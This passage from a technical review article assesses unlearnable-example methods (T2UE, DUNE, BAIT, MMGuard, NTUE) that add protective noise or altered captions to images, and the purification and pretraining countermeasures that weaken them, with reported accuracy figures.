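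T2UE clearly provides some protection. On Flickr30k, the median position of the correct caption fell from 11th to 78th, although the generator had never seen the pictures. But error-minimizing noise, the 2021 method, protected better on all three datasets, by a wide margin on Flickr30k. Working without the picture weakens the protection, so an owner with a decent graphics card would do better with the older method.

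When comparing T2UE with MEM, Ma and colleagues used only MEM's image noise and left out its trigger words, on the grounds that ordinary users would not add them. The result shows that MEM loses almost all its protection when a trainer strips the words, but it doesn't show that T2UE is better than MEM as Liu and colleagues designed it. In Liu and colleagues' own test, the complete method lowered the Flickr30k score to 3.8%, from an unprotected score similar to the one in Ma and colleagues' test.

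T2UE was the fastest method, taking 0.3 hours to make noise for Flickr8k, compared with 1.1 hours for error-minimizing noise and 10.2 hours for the five-word version of MEM. T2UE's time excludes training its generator, while TAP's 4.1 hours include training the model it needs first. This exclusion hardly matters for a service with many users, since it trains the generator only once.

### Classification and augmentation

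T2UE's noise also works against ordinary classifiers, although its generator was trained on captioned pictures without class labels. Ma and colleagues generated noise from template sentences and added it to CIFAR-10. With one noise pattern per class, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.34% to 10.02%, about the level of random guessing. With a different pattern for each image, it fell to 13.76%. Both accuracies are slightly lower than those for error-minimizing noise in the same test. The per-image noise was less effective against VGG-11, which still reached 28.43% accuracy.

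However, the owner must know the classes to give each one its own pattern, whereas UC does not require that knowledge. Yu and colleagues had also already protected a classification dataset without seeing its images in 2021, using random patches that left accuracy at 17.00% in this test. T2UE's advance is in protecting captioned data, which has no classes for such patches to mark.

Ma and colleagues then tried three augmentations on CIFAR-10: MixUp, CutOut (which erases a square from each training image) and AutoAugment (which applies a preset mixture of changes in colour and shape). Accuracy stayed below 15% with all three. That is a good result against routine training, but none of these augmentations is designed to remove noise. JPEG compression, which had badly weakened UnSeg's protection, would have been a more useful test. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective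 noise, classes UnSeg, MEM and T2UE as "Non-Adaptive", but credits some other methods with resisting purification or changes in training.

### Partial coverage and varied captions

The 10.02% figure depends on protecting the whole training set. When Ma and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with the same class-wise noise, the classifier was still usable, with an accuracy of 68.44%. With 20% protected, accuracy was 79.46%. They took this as evidence that even partial protection degrades a model. They may be right, but they did not report how well the model would have done if trained on the clean images alone, a comparison Huang and colleagues had made in 2021. Without it, the results don't show whether the protected images harmed the model or simply added nothing.

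Ma and colleagues also tested whether T2UE depends on the exact wording of captions, since people describe the same picture differently. The answer also matters because a trainer can replace the original captions with model-written ones. They used GIT, Microsoft's captioning model, to write varied descriptions, and altered the pictures with crops, flips and rotations. They concluded that the protection still worked.

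These results support only weak conclusions because, under these conditions, the model learned very little even from unprotected data. Its Hit@10 on Flickr30k was 8.1%, compared with 49.3% earlier, and T2UE lowered it to 3.0%. On Flickr8k the score was 5.4% without protection and 5.6% with it. The test would need a much stronger baseline to show whether the noise prevents a model from learning to match pictures and captions.

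Ma and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguous or badly written captions may weaken T2UE's protection. This could seriously limit its use on social media, where a caption is often a joke or a date. Qu and colleagues likewise described T2UE as a method for images with high-quality descriptions. Ma and colleagues also conceded that T2UE does not yet surpass methods that use the image, and they expected more training data and a more capable generator to narrow the gap.

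## Countermeasures and pretrained models, 2023 to 2026

Unlearnable noise protects an image only if it remains when training starts and is easier for the target model to learn than the image's content. Trainers can therefore try to overcome the protection by cleaning the images first or by starting from a model that already recognizes their content.

### Removing the noise

Saving images as JPEGs is a simple form of purification, because compression keeps a picture's broad shapes and discards fine detail, where most unlearnable noise lies. Converting images to greyscale removes noise that depends on colour. Researchers proposed both countermeasures in 2023, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured their effect on CIFAR-10 in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. A ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimizing noise reached 18.26% accuracy. Compressing the images first raised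 this to 78.91%, and converting them to greyscale instead raised it to 89.09%. Compression brought accuracy to about 80% for eleven of the twelve older methods in the comparison.

Their own method, DUNE, combines two kinds of noise so that no simple filter removes both. The owner solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big),\qquad y^*=(y+3)\bmod k$$

where $f_\theta$ is a surrogate that the owner has already trained, $y$ is the number of the image's class and $k$ is the number of classes. The noise makes the surrogate classify an aeroplane as a cat, for example, because cats come three places later in CIFAR-10's list. The owner does this once for fine pixel noise, within a budget of 8/255, and once for a colour shift that adds fixed amounts of red, green and blue to every image in a class. JPEG compression leaves the colour shift largely intact, and greyscale leaves the pixel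 noise.

With DUNE, compression raised accuracy only from 13.26% to 28.88%. Purification with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, raised it to 57.49%. Evening out each image's colour channels before compression raised it to 67.97%, so someone who knows how the noise works can undo much of the protection. The comparison also favours DUNE, because its colour shift is added on top of the 8/255 budget and is limited only by tests of visual similarity. On captioned pictures, DUNE did no better than error-minimizing noise, the 2021 method. DUNE cut Hit@10 on Flickr8k from 22.7% to 13.9%, and Liu and colleagues had measured 13.8% for the older method.

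Trainers can do more if they have both the original and protected versions of some pictures. *BridgePure* (2024), presented at NeurIPS in 2025, shows that a small number of such pairs is enough to train a diffusion bridge, a generative model that turns one kind of image into another, which the trainer then uses to clean the remaining protected images. A single pair already reveals class-wise noise, but a diffusion bridge can also handle noise that differs from image to image. The reported results come from the best of several settings for each kind of protection, so they represent the worst case for the protection.

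Pairs of original and protected pictures can leak through the protection service, because anyone who submits a picture gets a protected copy back. *BridgePure* suggests that services verify who owns the data. T2UE makes that check difficult because the service receives only a caption, not the picture. A trainer could also send captions for their own pictures, add the returned noise, and collect as many pairs as they liked.

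### Pretrained models

To measure how much pretraining weakens the protection, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 images protected in several ways.

| Noise on the training images | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Fu and colleagues' robust noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
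| Ren and colleagues' combined noise | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| One-for-All | 41.34% | 65.70% |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Their main comparison leaves out UC, MEM and T2UE. Of the methods it includes, One-for-All is the most similar to UC, and it did poorly even though its generator uses CLIP. On CIFAR-100, error-minimizing noise lowered the same pretrained model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

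A new network has no useful features, so the noise is the easiest thing for it to learn. A pretrained network already responds to features such as fur and wheels and only has to connect them to the labels. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy on clean test images fell at each step. They also found that training on data with error-minimizing noise hardly changed a new network's parameters, but changed a pretrained network's about as much as training on clean data did. Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate barely helped the data owner, as accuracy was still 59.84%.

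In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to the early layers. They froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned the rest on images with autoregressive noise, a 2022 design. Accuracy was 79.27% with the first two of the four blocks frozen, but 12.41% with the last two frozen. Early layers respond mostly to the coarse structure of natural images, while the noise is mostly finer detail. In the frozen layers, the features of a clean image and its protected copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means identical directions), so little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning.

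Few-shot prompt learning changes even less of the model. The trainer keeps CLIP's parameters fixed and uses a handful of labelled images to learn a short prompt made of numbers instead of words. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A3* on seven datasets with error-minimizing noise. CoCoOp, a standard method, averaged 65.47%, and their countermeasure, which adversarially aligns image and text features, averaged 82.43%. CLIP can recognize many everyday things before it sees any of the owner's pictures, so there is little learning left for the noise to prevent.

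### What makes noise effective

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, found that linear shortcuts only partly explain why unlearnable noise works. Yu and colleagues had explained the noise as a shortcut that even a linear model can use. But linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 images still reached more than 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks fell to as little as 10%. Some effective noise, including the autoregressive kind, is not linearly separable.

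They proposed mutual information as a better measure. For the features $Z$ that a model computes from clean images and the features $Z'$ from their protected copies, it is

$$I(Z;Z')=\int \log\frac{dP_{Z,Z'}}{d(P_Z\times P_{Z'})}\,dP_{Z,Z'}$$

where $P_{Z,Z'}$ is the joint distribution of the two sets of features, and $P_Z$ and $P_{Z'}$ are their separate distributions. The value is zero if knowing one set says nothing about the other. By their estimate it was 0.71 with no noise, 0.67 with random noise, which does no harm to training, and 0.64 with error-minimizing noise. Across the methods they tested, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78).

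The authors then proved that, if each class's features roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, packing them closer together lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. Noise designed to do this reduced the estimated mutual information to 0.50 and accuracy to 9.95%. However, mutual information is only a rough guide to accuracy. Ren and colleagues' noise and an older method, NTGA, had almost the same mutual information, 0.61, but left accuracies of 11% and 23%. The theory is consistent with the failures with pretrained models, because when early layers represent a picture and its protected copy almost identically, they preserve the information that the noise should destroy.

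### Noise designed for pretrained models, and certificates

BAIT, the method in the last row of the table above, trains the noise to override what a pretrained model recognizes. It solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

where $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $y^i$ is its label, and $\delta^i$ and $\delta^j$ are the noise patterns for classes $i$ and $j$. The constraint imitates the trainer, who fits images carrying their own class's noise to their true labels. The owner then adjusts the noise so that a dog with the "ship" pattern counts as a ship. The wrong classes start with those the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one and end with the least similar, which are the hardest to impose.

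BAIT is the strongest method so far for keeping images unlearnable by pretrained models. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 30 raised the accuracy of models trained on BAIT-protected images to only 20.41%. A setting of 10 raised it to 68.08% but visibly damaged the images. However, BAIT needs class labels, and a single leaked pair of clean and protected images reveals its class-wise noise.

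Wang, Ni and colleagues instead made the noise resemble natural image content in the early layers. While computing the noise, they penalized the surrogate model when its early-layer channels varied together differently from those of a frozen reference model. With ImageNet pretraining and frozen early layers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 32.96% under their noise, compared with 65.19% under error-minimizing noise. When they pretrained the target model to extract more meaning in its early layers, accuracy under their noise rose as high as 55.29%. They did not compare their method with BAIT.

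Tests like these cover only the countermeasures someone has thought to try. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, which Derui Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, offers a certificate instead. According to Wang, Ni and colleagues, the method uses a technique called parametric smoothing to derive an upper limit on the test accuracy a model can achieve. The technique adds random noise to a surrogate's parameters and measures the resulting models' accuracy. The limit therefore covers only models whose parameters lie within a certain distance of the surrogate's, which may exclude those with a different architecture or starting point. It also doesn't cover trainers who purify the images. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* accordingly classes the method as white-box, meaning its evidence comes from the model it is meant to defeat.

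### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models, such as LLaVA, take images and text as input and produce text. Trainers usually fine-tune an existing model, so a data owner has to protect images from a model with a great deal of prior knowledge. The model can also learn from the text that accompanies each image, and noise added to the image cannot hide that text.

Zhao and colleagues designed MMGuard to protect both. It adds noise of up to 8/255 to the image and inserts a short trigger into the text, and it optimizes the two together to minimize

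$$\ell=\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{train}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{bind}}$$

The first term is the model's ordinary training loss, as in error-minimizing noise. The second, $\ell_{\text{bind}}$, depends on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to each word of the answer. In one version of MMGuard, $\ell_{\text{bind}}$ is low when the answer draws on the trigger and the noisiest patches of the image instead of the real content. In another, it is low when attention on the protected item differs in any way from attention on the clean one. Clean test questions contain neither the trigger nor the noise, so a model that depends on them should do badly.

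Zhao and colleagues proved that a model that learns these links must distribute its attention differently on clean inputs. The proof doesn't show that the model's answers get worse, or that a trainer's model will learn the links.

They tested MMGuard on nine open models and six question-answering datasets, covering everyday scenes, science, medical images and documents. Protection was strongest on the surrogate model, where it often cancelled the whole benefit of fine-tuning. On five models from other families, it usually lowered accuracy by two to eight percentage points. This cancelled the benefit for InternVL3.5 on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Fine-tuning on clean data raised its accuracy from 54.9% to 60.8%, while fine-tuning on protected data left it at 54.9%. Protection did little to stop Llama 3.2 from learning to answer questions about text in photographs.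 Its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 82.0% with clean data and to 76.0% with protected data, though some of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format.

Adaptive trainers reduced these margins further. Purifying the images and normalizing the text with a language model shrank the gap between protected and clean data to less than four points. Adversarial training was a poor choice, since on RealWorldQA it produced a model nearly 18 points worse than one simply fine-tuned on the protected data. MMGuard also makes the text less natural to read. Three people and three language models rated its naturalness at 2.00 out of 3, compared with 2.86 for the originals.

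### Captions that name someone else

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on captioned photographs of Donald Trump and a general set of captioned pictures. They then asked the model who was in 200 other photographs of him. Their method, NTUE, has a language model rewrite the captions. One version mentions Joe Biden alongside Trump, and the other replaces Trump's name with Biden's.

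| Protection | 100 training images | 20 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| MEM | 98% | 83% | 70% |
| NTUE, both names | 93.5% | 91% | 84% |
| NTUE, Biden's name only | 0% | 0% | 22.5% |

With 100 images, error-minimizing noise and MEM had almost no effect. Replacing the name reduced correct identification to 0%, and it did the same for ten of eleven pairs of film actors. Adding image noise to the photographs with Biden's name made the replacement less effective, raising correct identification from 0% to 81.5%.

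Yi and colleagues describe their captions as factually accurate and free of misinformation. That is hard to accept for the version that works, since a caption that calls a photograph of Trump a photograph of Biden is false. Readers who know both men will notice the error, but those who don't, or who can't see the picture and rely on the caption, will be misled. The other person named has not agreed to this either. The version that keeps both names is less misleading but gives almost no protection.

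These captions are also a doubtful case of unlearnable data, because the model learned the associations in them. If it gives Biden's name for Trump's face, as the method intends, anyone who knows about the swap can still use it to find Trump. A private person who used a false name throughout would hide their name but not their face. A trainer could also replace the captions with ones from a model that already recognizes the person.

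### Protection that owners cannot update

In 2022, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised an objection to protective noise for face photographs, and it applies to all these methods. Owners must choose the noise before they publish a picture, and they cannot change it in copies that others have already saved. Trainers need to succeed only once and can keep those copies until a better model or countermeasure appears, so the noise has to withstand future methods as well as present ones.

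Later evidence supports them. In 2023, researchers found that JPEG compression restores most of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise, and people who had posted pictures with that noise in 2021 could do nothing about it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, the 2026 survey that Ma co-wrote, acknowledges that owners cannot re-optimize their noise after release, and says that claims of protection fail most often against trainers who know about the protection. It puts UC in the same "Non-Adaptive" class as MEM and T2UE. New noise such as BAIT helps only with pictures that have not yet been posted.

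The best reply is that protection can be worth having even if it eventually fails. The survey proposes measuring how much extra data, computation or adaptation a trainer needs to get a usable model, not only whether the noise prevents learning. Delay is also useful, particularly for material that becomes less sensitive or commercially valuable over time, such as pictures of an unreleased product. A scraper with billions of other images may also decide not to bother cleaning a few protected ones.

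Whether unlearnable noise deters trainers depends on the countermeasure and on what the trainer wants. Compressing images takes almost no work, and most trainers would fine-tune a pretrained model anyway, so noise that fails against either adds no real work. Running a diffusion model over every image and a language model over every caption does take extra compute, though the amount per item is small for a determined trainer. The extra work is least likely to deter a company that wants to recognize a particular person's face, because it cannot use someone else's photographs instead, and the face stays recognizable for years after the noise has stopped working.
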